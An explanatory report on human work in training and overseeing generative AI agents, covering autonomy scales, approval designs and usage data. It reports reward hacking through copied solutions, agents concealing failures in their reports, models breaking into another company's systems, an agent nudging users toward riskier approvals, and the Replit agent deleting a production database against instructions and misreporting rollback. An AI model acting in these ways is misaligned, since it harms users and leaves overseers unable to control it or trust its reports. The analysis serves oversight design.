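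Checking programs can also reward the wrong thing. A model that has to repair some software might find the repaired version in the project's files and copy it, which passes every test. Getting a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. Krishnamurthy presents automatic checks as a good defence against it, but Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as a top concern, and one said that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. The interviewees are more convincing here because they build and use these graders. Automatic rewards remove the person who judges each attempt, but they create work for people who design the test and look for ways around it.

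### Experts write tasks and grading rules

Most office work has no answer key, so developers now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model can use to grade an answer. For a reply about a late parcel, a rubric might give four points for applying the refund policy correctly, three for the right delivery date, two for answering every question and one for a polite tone. A reply that got only the date wrong would score seven out of ten. The grading is automatic, but a person had to decide how much each criterion counts, such as making the refund policy worth four times as much as tone.

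A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a contractor who did this work for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. She and several hundred others made up questions users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. By comparison, a typical InstructGPT answer in 2022 was a sentence or two.

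Developers also buy simulated workplaces where agents can practise, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with tasks and graders attached. According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. They cite an estimate from the start-up Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If that is right, a badly made task can waste more money on computing than it cost to write. Mercor and other data companies that used to sell mainly human labels now sell these simulated workplaces too.

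Many people do this work, though most of the figures come from the companies that recruit them. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. By October 2026, according to 凤凰网, Mercor claimed that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report, cites Mercor's claims that it pays out over $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour. Those figures would amount to about 36,000 hours of work a day, or 4,500 people working eight hours each.

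Expertise has become the expensive part of the human work. Mercor's compilation of salary data, also in the Swedish report, puts the average for AI trainers at $31 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour.

Some contractors hired for this work use AI to do it. According to Mint, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees raised the same worry about contractors who build tasks. A supplier's headcount may therefore overstate how much human judgement went into a model.

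Developers are also trying to automate rubric writing. *ARES* (2026) describes software that generates questions, answers and rubrics from documents of the kind used in pretraining, so that reinforcement learning can cover open-ended subjects. *RubiCap* (2026) applies model-written rubrics to image descriptions. Reference descriptions and rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents an image, while commercial human annotation at $5–10 an image would have cost $250,000–500,000. The paper also claims better descriptions than human annotators produce, but this task is fairly easy to check because a description can be compared with the image. A model that writes a rubric for refund disputes has no such reference unless someone provides the refund policy.

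### Less work per task, but still a lot of work

The claim that generative AI needs less human work than earlier AI is largely true for each new task. ImageNet took millions of human judgements to support one task, recognising what is in a picture. The InstructGPT contractors wrote or ranked answers for about 46,000 prompts, and the resulting model could draft, summarise, classify, rewrite and answer questions. Ranking nine answers takes longer than confirming that a photograph shows a dog, so the gap in hours is smaller than the gap between the numbers of judgements and prompts, but still wide.

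The model also applied some of what it learned to tasks that people had rarely demonstrated. About 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because having people supervise a model on every task would be "prohibitively expensive".

The email firm's staff would have to label several hundred emails to build a classifier for refund requests, but they can start using a generative model by writing a page of instructions and attaching the refund policy. They would still need to label a smaller set of emails with the right answers to test how well the model works.

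The total amount of human work has not obviously fallen. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, while Mercor, a supplier of contractors, now claims 30,000 a week. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Mercor serves many developers and its contractors work on many projects, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have dropped out of the process. Their work has moved from labelling the material that goes into a model to judging its output, and more recently to writing the tests used to judge that output.

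### Training does not check a particular reply

The people who help to train a model do the labeller's job, so they don't check the replies that the email firm's customers receive.

Suppose a customer emails about a missing parcel, and the model promises a refund that the firm's policy doesn't allow. The contractors finished their work before the customer wrote, and they never saw the policy. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. The contractor in 凤凰网's report knew even less. Her managers would not tell her whose model she was training or what it was for.

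A labeller who ranks a good answer highly during training makes similar answers more likely but does not rule out bad ones. Training changes the probabilities of different replies, and the system normally picks each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same email can get a correct reply one day and an incorrect one the next.

InstructGPT illustrates the difference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Human feedback had roughly halved the problem, but a user reading an InstructGPT answer still couldn't tell from the training whether it was one of the 21%. Newer models may make far fewer errors, but their users still can't tell from the training which answers are wrong. If the email firm's system got only 1% of its replies wrong, it would produce ten bad replies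 a day, and the training records wouldn't identify them.

The problem is greater for agents, which can combine actions in ways that no one listed beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot cover all of these combinations, so people also need to assess what an agent does while it runs. In set-up C, nobody does this before a reply goes out, whether the supplier used 40 or 30,000 contractors to train its model.

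## Establishing how much a system does without asking

The same model can run set-ups A, B and C, so a description of the model isn't enough to establish how much a system does without asking. To find out, an assessor can list the tools and accounts the system can use, identify which actions run without approval, check who sets the goal and who can stop the work, and then place the system on a scale of autonomy. The scale comes last because it only summarises the findings of the earlier steps.

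### The agent's cycle

An agent works by repeating a short cycle of four steps:

1. The model reads its context, which holds the firm's instructions, the customer's message and the results of any earlier actions.
2. The model chooses an action by producing a tool call, or it produces a final answer and the cycle ends.
3. The software around the model runs the tool call.
4. The software adds the result to the context, where the model reads it, and the cycle starts again.

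Suppose a customer writes that her parcel is ten days late and she wants her $40 back. The agent might look up the order in the first cycle, open the refund policy in the second, pay the refund in the third and send a reply in the fourth. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the order record had shown a delivery that morning, the agent might have asked the customer a question instead of paying the refund.

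An approval prompt interrupts the cycle between steps 2 and 3. When the software receives the call to refund $40, it shows the call to an employee before running it. If the employee refuses, the software normally adds the refusal to the context and the model chooses something else. The employee decides only on the refund, not on the choices that led to it, such as which records the agent opened, unless the software stopped for those too.

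An agent can also stop because the model produces a question instead of a tool call. This may look like an approval prompt to the employee, but it happens only if the model recognises that it should ask. Feng and colleagues treat this as an open problem, because an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may still misjudge which actions are consequential. A firm that writes "always ask before paying a refund" in the model's instructions depends on the model's judgement, unless the software also holds every call to the refund tool until someone approves it. One way to check is to delete the instruction in a test copy and see whether a refund goes through without approval.

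### List the tools and accounts

For each tool, the list should show what the tool does, which account it uses and what else that account allows. The last item is easy to miss. If the email firm gives its agent an employee's login to look up orders, the same login may also let it cancel orders and change delivery addresses. A product sheet that describes the tool as "order lookup" would understate what the agent can do.

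General-purpose tools make the list harder to write. The example agent in Feng and colleagues' paper can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the screen of a computer it shares with its user. Such an agent may be able to do most of what the user can do on that machine, so listing the accounts the user has logged in to is more informative than naming the four tools.

Other agents also belong on the list. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. If one agent hands work to a second and approves each of its actions, a supplier could truthfully say that the second agent needs its user's approval for every action, even though no person approves any of them.

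The list goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool or connects the agent to another system. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", issued by an outside body, that would state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent can operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. A firm can apply the same rule to its own list without waiting for certificates.

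### Find the actions that run without approval

The next step is to mark each tool according to whether its calls run at once, wait for a person or are unavailable to the agent. For the email firm, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Save a draft | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Send a reply | Unavailable; staff send it | Runs for routine replies | Runs |
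| Pay a refund | Unavailable; staff pay it | Waits | Runs |

This records what happens now, and which actions ought to wait is a separate decision.

A product's default settings are a poor guide to how people use it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that many users turn on automatic approval. Two employees with the same product can therefore let it do very different amounts without asking. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists other features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that affect how much runs unattended, including background sessions and scheduled work. In the most autonomous setups, an agent takes tasks from a queue and a person steps in only when something fails.

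An assessor can start by reading the system's code, which takes little effort and carries no risk because nothing has to run. Feng and colleagues point out that the code does not show how the user and the agent interact, so the assessor also needs a log from real use. The log should come from the software that runs the tools. An agent's own summary is less reliable because agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

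Counting the approvals in the log can mislead if the count ignores what the actions were. Suppose each of the 1,000 emails in set-up B takes three tool calls (looking up the order, opening the policy and sending the reply) and 60 of them need a fourth call to issue a refund. The agent then makes 3,060 calls a day, and an employee approves only the 60 refunds, or about 2%. One could accurately report either that 98% of the agent's actions run without approval or that staff approve every dollar it pays out.

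### Find who sets the goal and who can stop the work

In a chat, a person sets each goal by typing a request. At the email firm, an employee might choose which emails to pass to the agent, or the software might start a new task for every email that arrives. In the second case, the firm's written instructions set the general goal, the customer's message sets the specific one, and the agent may be working without any employee knowing.

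The assessor needs to know who can stop the system, how soon they would learn of a problem and what the stop button does. If the agent answers 1,000 emails that arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, a fault that begins just after an hourly check could affect 125 customers before anyone sees it. The button might cancel one action, pause one task or shut down everything. A shutdown in the middle of a task can cause further problems, such as a refund that goes out with no email to explain it.

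### Place the system on a scale

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Their table ran to three pages. Later writers usually give a condensed version, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, did:

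1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
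9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The important boundary for oversight is between levels 5 and 6, where the person stops being in the loop. A reply that waits ten minutes in a queue with a stop button is at level 6. The replies in set-up C are at level 8, because staff find out about them by opening the log.

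This scale works well for a single decision but less well for an agent, which makes many decisions in one task and can be at a different level for each. Set-up B is at level 5 for refunds and about level 8 for routine replies, so an average would not describe how it handles either.

Feng and colleagues designed their scale for agents. It has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user:

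| Level and user's role | Who plans | When the agent involves the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | It acts when the user calls on it, or makes a suggestion and waits | Control the whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Often, in both directions | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | When it needs expertise or preferences | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
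| 4. Approver | The agent | When it cannot proceed, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Approve or refuse |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Never | Read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same agent and the same request: a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 2, the user might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis. At level 3, the agent writes a plan, changes it in response to comments and asks which topics to explore further. At level 4, it shows its plan without inviting comments and interrupts the user only for things like a login. At level 5, it delivers a finished report.

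Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user in both, but they differ in what the agent asks. A level 3 agent might ask what format the user wants for the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

On this scale, the email firm's staff have to count as the users, because a customer's email starts the work but the customer cannot approve or stop anything.

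- Set-up A is at level 1. The agent only suggests a draft, and an employee controls the final text. If staff only click "send", they are approvers in practice, although the software still allows them to be operators.
- Set-up B is at level 4. The agent handles emails by itself and stops for an action that the firm specified in advance.
- Set-up C is at level 5. Staff can read the log and switch the system off.

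Systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much they do without asking. Suppose the firm decides that set-up B should ask only about refunds above $100, and 50 of the day's 60 refunds are smaller than that. Employees then approve ten refunds a day instead of 60, yet the system stays at level 4. Reports of a level should therefore always include the list of actions it is based on.

Two levels of autonomy can also be closer in risk than they look. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money by itself and another that can do so after one simple approval. A safety test that only recorded whether each agent succeeded alone would make the second look much safer, though the risks are similar if a user is likely to click "yes".

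Level numbers mean little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces several scales, including one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the AI plays a substantial part but only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent runs the work. A product described as "consultant level" could therefore mean either. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

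Feng and colleagues also propose assigning levels with a test they call an assisted evaluation. The tester sets a required success rate and runs the agent on a set of tasks without helping it. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then while giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the required rate. For example, an email agent that must get 95% of refund cases right might get 88% right alone and 96% when an employee can reject its proposed refunds, so the test would put it at level 4.

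This seems useful for choosing a set-up, but it measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy. The settings and the log are better evidence of how much a system does now without asking.

### How much people let agents do

The most detailed public figures on agents in use come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. For Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and time each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. For software that other businesses build on its models, it could see only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Anthropic's model, Claude, then classified the data, for instance by judging whether a person seemed to be involved in a call.

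The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users worked with the agent differently.

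People's habits differed with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible but not established, because experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Not every interruption corrects an error, either. About 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17%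 happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

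Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where it might seem most useful. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

The 73% could be too high or too low. When Anthropic's staff checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound. However, a customer's staff might review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. Even if the 73% is correct, about 270,000 calls in the sample show no sign of a person.

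These data all come from one vendor, whose model assigned the labels. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works, so supervision is easier than in most fields. Some calls may have been tests with no real consequences. Long tasks also count for more in the sample because they contain many calls, each of which could be selected separately.

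The averages are a poor guide to a particular firm. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and set-up C sends 1,000 of these a day. If the agent makes about three tool calls for each email, around a third of its calls are irreversible, which is about 40 times the average share in Anthropic's sample.

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent, and occasionally to more than 100.

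People who knew more about the task handed over more of it. In a typical session, an instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to 12. A long run of unapproved actions may therefore come from a user who knew exactly what to ask for rather than a careless one. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which no one is present to give the next instruction, so it does not cover set-ups B and C. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

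How people reach a model also matters. Anthropic found in one edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, that users were learning, getting feedback or refining a task with the model in just over half of conversations on its chat website. In traffic from other companies' software, most use was automated.

### Why a time horizon does not measure autonomy

News reports often illustrate how autonomous agents have become by citing time horizons from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in May 2026, "at least" 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the 16-hour estimate as near the limit of what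 METR could measure without new tasks. METR called its June 2026 figures not robust, so the recent horizons are long, but their exact length is uncertain.

METR's five hours and the roughly 42 minutes at Claude Code's 99.9th percentile measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people let the agent use only a small part of its ability. METR's figure is the time a person would take to do the task, whereas the length of a turn is the time the agent takes. An agent might finish a task that would take a person five hours in 20 minutes, or spend 40 minutes on a simple one because it has to wait for a slow program. METR's tests also have no user who can interrupt and no real consequences, while a turn in Claude Code ends as soon as the agent asks a question.

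Anthropic explains most of this and says it does not try to draw conclusions across the two measures. Yet it concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is too weak to support that. Giving the same agent similar tasks with more and less freedom, then comparing the results, would provide better evidence.

A time horizon is even less useful to the email firm. It is based on a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for refunds, and even a long horizon doesn't show whether the software lets a payment through.

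### Agents in the AI companies' own research

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the share of research that AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The first measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude operated at AL4, where the AI "leads", for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where the AI at least collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

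At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% is therefore compatible with a person approving every result, though the index doesn't show how often that happened. "Leads" sounds as if people had stepped back, as does "driven by", which is how Ghaffary describes the work in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

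The method is another reason for caution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. If both copies tend to overrate AI's contribution, that bias would affect both stages.

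The oversight figures are more informative about what happens without a person. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions in the month. A second program examined completed work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. The check before each action resembles an approval prompt, but a program does the approving. The figures leave out any review by employees of the agents they supervise.

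Anthropic's earlier survey of its employees points to less independence than the index might suggest. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it.

In September 2026, OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Many of the successes were therefore joint work, which a success rate alone would not show.

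Figures on how much code AI writes have the same weakness. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. This is set-up A on a very large scale. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Anthropic's evidence of AI building AI showed faster coding under human direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect when code is written faster but a person still has to read it.

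METR, an outside non-profit, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and reported in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is still better evidence than a company's rating of itself, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

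### Autonomy granted and autonomy taken

The scales describe the autonomy that people have granted to a system, which may be more or less than it uses. An agent with automatic approval may still stop to ask a question, and an agent may also do something nobody authorised. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their authorisation. Ghaffary reports that in one case OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

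Less dramatic cases can arise when the software allows more than anyone intended. Suppose the email firm's agent settles a complaint by cancelling the customer's order. The employee's login permitted this, so no barrier failed, but the firm had meant the agent only to look up orders. The supplier might blame the firm for granting the permission, and the firm might blame the agent for going too far. The distinction hardly matters to the customer, and either way the remedy is to give the agent an account that can only read orders. A written instruction not to cancel orders would make a repeat less likely but not impossible.

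An agent might also gain autonomy through the people who supervise it. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Because each approval would be genuine, no breach would appear in the log. In a more ordinary case, with no bad intent, an employee who is tired of prompts turns on automatic approval for one busy afternoon and never turns it off.

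Comparing the log with the list of permitted actions reveals some of these problems. If an action is in the log but not on the list, the list was incomplete, the agent's account had too many permissions or the agent got past a restriction. A steady fall in the number of approvals, with no recorded decision to change the settings, suggests that someone has granted autonomy without telling the person responsible for the system. Neither check will find an action that is missing from the log, so the agent's account should not have permission to edit or delete the log.

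## Choosing what a person must approve

Whoever sets up a system's review process must decide which actions need a person's approval. Each approval takes staff time and makes reviewers more likely to approve the next one carelessly, but an action that skips approval could do serious damage.

A firm can use five basic arrangements, alone or in combination. The table applies them to the email firm's 1,000 emails a day, assuming three minutes per email unless stated otherwise.

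| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Can it stop an error before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every output | 50 hours, or 8.3 hours at 30 seconds each | Yes |
| Approve only named kinds of action | 2.5 hours for 50 emails that involve refunds | Yes, for those actions |
| Review a random sample | 2.5 hours for 50 emails | Only if the sampled emails wait |
| Watch and be able to stop | Eight hours, the whole working day | Yes, if the person notices in time |
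| Audit afterwards | One hour for 20 unusual cases | No |

### What each arrangement offers and costs

Approving every output can catch errors that nobody predicted, because no one has to decide in advance which emails are risky. But spending three minutes on each email would occupy more than six full-time employees, who might take little longer to write the replies themselves. At 30 seconds each, one employee could almost review them all in a day. Half a minute is enough to read a short reply but not to open the order record and check the facts, yet the firm could truthfully say in either case that a person approves every email.

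Requiring approval only for named kinds of action lets reviewers spend their time where errors do the most harm. Spending three minutes on each of the 50 refund emails takes only 2.5 hours. But somebody has to name the risky actions beforehand, and the software has to recognise them. If it holds only calls to the refund tool for approval, a reply that promises a free replacement will go out without review.

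Anthropic's Claude apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". In Anthropic's example, a user lets Claude read a calendar at any time but approves each invitation before it goes out. The company concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding agent therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before the agent starts and can still intervene later. At the email firm, an employee might approve a plan to refund all 40 customers whose parcels were on the same delayed lorry. The employee would then make one decision instead of 40, but a mistake in the plan would affect all 40 customers.

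A random sample is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. If ten of the 1,000 replies are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Over 20 working days, however, staff would read 1,000 replies and, if they recognised every error, could expect to find about ten. Finding ten would suggest a true error rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The sample has to be random, because the estimate will be misleading if staff choose emails that look suspicious.

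Watching with a stop button takes less work than approving each reply only when the person follows something simpler than the individual replies, such as the total refunded each hour. If the emails arrive evenly over eight hours, a reply goes out every 29 seconds. An employee who watches and tries to read every reply has no more time for each one than an employee who skims and approves them, and any reply the watcher misses still goes out. Following the hourly total can reveal a fault that affects many customers at once, but a single bad reply will probably go unnoticed.

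Auditing afterwards costs the least and never delays a customer. Staff can take their time over each case and search the log for patterns that no single email would reveal, such as three refunds to one customer in a week. But they find errors only after they have happened, so an audit on its own suits only mistakes that the firm can safely correct later.

### Whether the action can be undone

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the application's production database, which holds the live data rather than a test copy. Lemkin said the database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

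Lemkin's instruction was text in the model's context, and nothing in the software held the command until he responded. An approval prompt at that point would have taken him a few seconds to answer. It would have been worthwhile even if the agent had already run hundreds of harmless commands, because one deletion can destroy months of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is a stronger protection than an approval prompt because it doesn't depend on anyone reading carefully. It is usually better to block an action than to require approval for it if the agent never needs to take it.

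Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state), although the agent had reported that this would not work. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the backups as well as the action. An agent's report is poor evidence of whether it can. A firm can find out by performing the action in a test copy, asking an employee to reverse it and timing the reversal. The firm should treat a deletion as permanent if nobody has ever restored the backup.

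An action most needs a person's approval when it is both hard to undo and seriously harmful if wrong. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, so a firm that required approval for everything irreversible would have its staff review every reply, even though most bad replies do little harm because a second email can correct them.

### Harm, volume and speed

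When the harm is financial, the firm can compare it with the cost of review. Approval pays for itself if:

**chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of one review**

Suppose an employee costs the firm $24 an hour, so a three-minute review costs $1.20, and 2% of the refunds the system proposes are wrong. If the reviewer catches every wrong refund, the review breaks even at a refund of $1.20/0.02 = $60. If the reviewer catches only half, it breaks even at $120. The firm therefore can't set a sensible threshold until it has measured how many wrong refunds its reviewers catch.

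The calculation treats errors as independent, but they may not be. A fault could cause the system to pay a $50 refund to 500 customers in one afternoon, for a loss of $25,000, even though no single payment would reach the threshold. Customers might also discover that small claims go through automatically and exploit this. A daily limit handles both problems fairly cheaply. The software could pay small refunds by itself until they total $1,000 that day, then hold the rest for an employee to approve.

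The formula shouldn't be used for some harms. A wrong delivery date is an inconvenience, but telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use could cause a fire. The firm should hold every reply about a product recall for approval, even if the system has never got one wrong, because the few cases it has seen are weak evidence that it will get the next one right.

Approving a high volume of actions takes a lot of staff time, and high speed can make approval impossible. Volume and speed often go together, as in the advertising auctions where nobody could have read each prediction. But even when a system is fast, some of its actions can wait for approval. A customer who has waited ten days for a parcel can usually wait until the afternoon for a refund, so staff at the email firm could approve refunds in two batches a day. If an action can't wait, the options are to limit its size, block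 it or accept the errors.

In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who runs the advisory firm CXAmplify, divides decisions into three classes. An agent can decide cases that follow fixed rules, such as the routing of packages. A person reviews the exceptions that the agent flags, such as an unusual return. A person also makes the final decision on legal, ethical or regulatory questions. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for the volume of decisions and relies on the agent to recognise exceptions.

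Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people sign off on agents' transactions where criteria such as legal review require it, and that the company is delegating more as its trust grows. In some cases, one agent checks another's work and decides whether a person must look at it. That saves time, but if the second agent misses a bad transaction, no person sees it. Cognizant could estimate how many it misses by having people review a random sample of the transactions it did not flag.

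### What the reviewer knows and may refuse

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. Suppose the agent proposes a $40 refund and writes, "The parcel is ten days late and the customer qualifies." If the approval screen shows only that sentence, the reviewer can check whether it makes sense but not whether it is true. The screen should also include the customer's message, the refund policy and the courier's tracking record, which might show that the parcel arrived yesterday.

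If the tracking record is wrong, a reviewer who relies on it will make the same mistake as the agent. For expensive cases, the reviewer may need a second source, such as a call to the courier.

The reviewer also needs to be able to say no. Leiva argues that companies should name the person responsible for a decision and let that person stop the process without penalty, because nobody will stop it if doing so gets them into trouble. The penalty may be indirect. If an employee has a target of 20 approvals an hour, a refusal that takes 15 minutes to explain uses up the time for five approvals. The firm could leave refusals out of the target or drop the target.

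Fern Halper, an industry analyst, distinguishes between reviewers who reason about the work and those who look at an output and click "approved". She also warns that staff may lose the knowledge they need to check the system. In a call centre, for example, an AI agent handles the simple cases that junior employees used to learn from and passes the difficult ones to them. Both points are opinions from a trade article, and the warning needs better evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The email firm could reduce the risk by having each reviewer answer some emails without a draft every week.

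### An arrangement for the email firm

The firm could improve on set-up B with a combination of approval, sampling and blocking:

| Action | Rule | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order, open the policy or save a draft | Always allow | None |
| Pay a refund | Needs approval (50 cases) | 2.5 hours |
| Refuse a refund | Needs approval (30 cases) | 1.5 hours |
| Send any other reply | Always allow, but staff read a random 50 the next morning | 2.5 hours |
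| Cancel an order, change an address or delete a record | Block | None |

This comes to 6.5 hours, less than the 8.3 hours needed to skim every email, and gives staff three minutes for each case they read. It also covers refusals, which set-up B might send as routine replies. The software could find these by holding any reply to a customer whose message mentions a refund or money back. Some customers will use other words, and the daily sample should show how often.

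The firm might later let small refunds through without approval, but only after it has measured how often the proposed refunds are wrong. Its case is fairly easy because it sends ordinary replies about parcels. If a generative system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a state benefit, the law limits the choice of what a person must approve.

### What the EU requires for high-risk uses

Most of the human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that must pass an outside assessment. The second is AI for specific uses in eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes.

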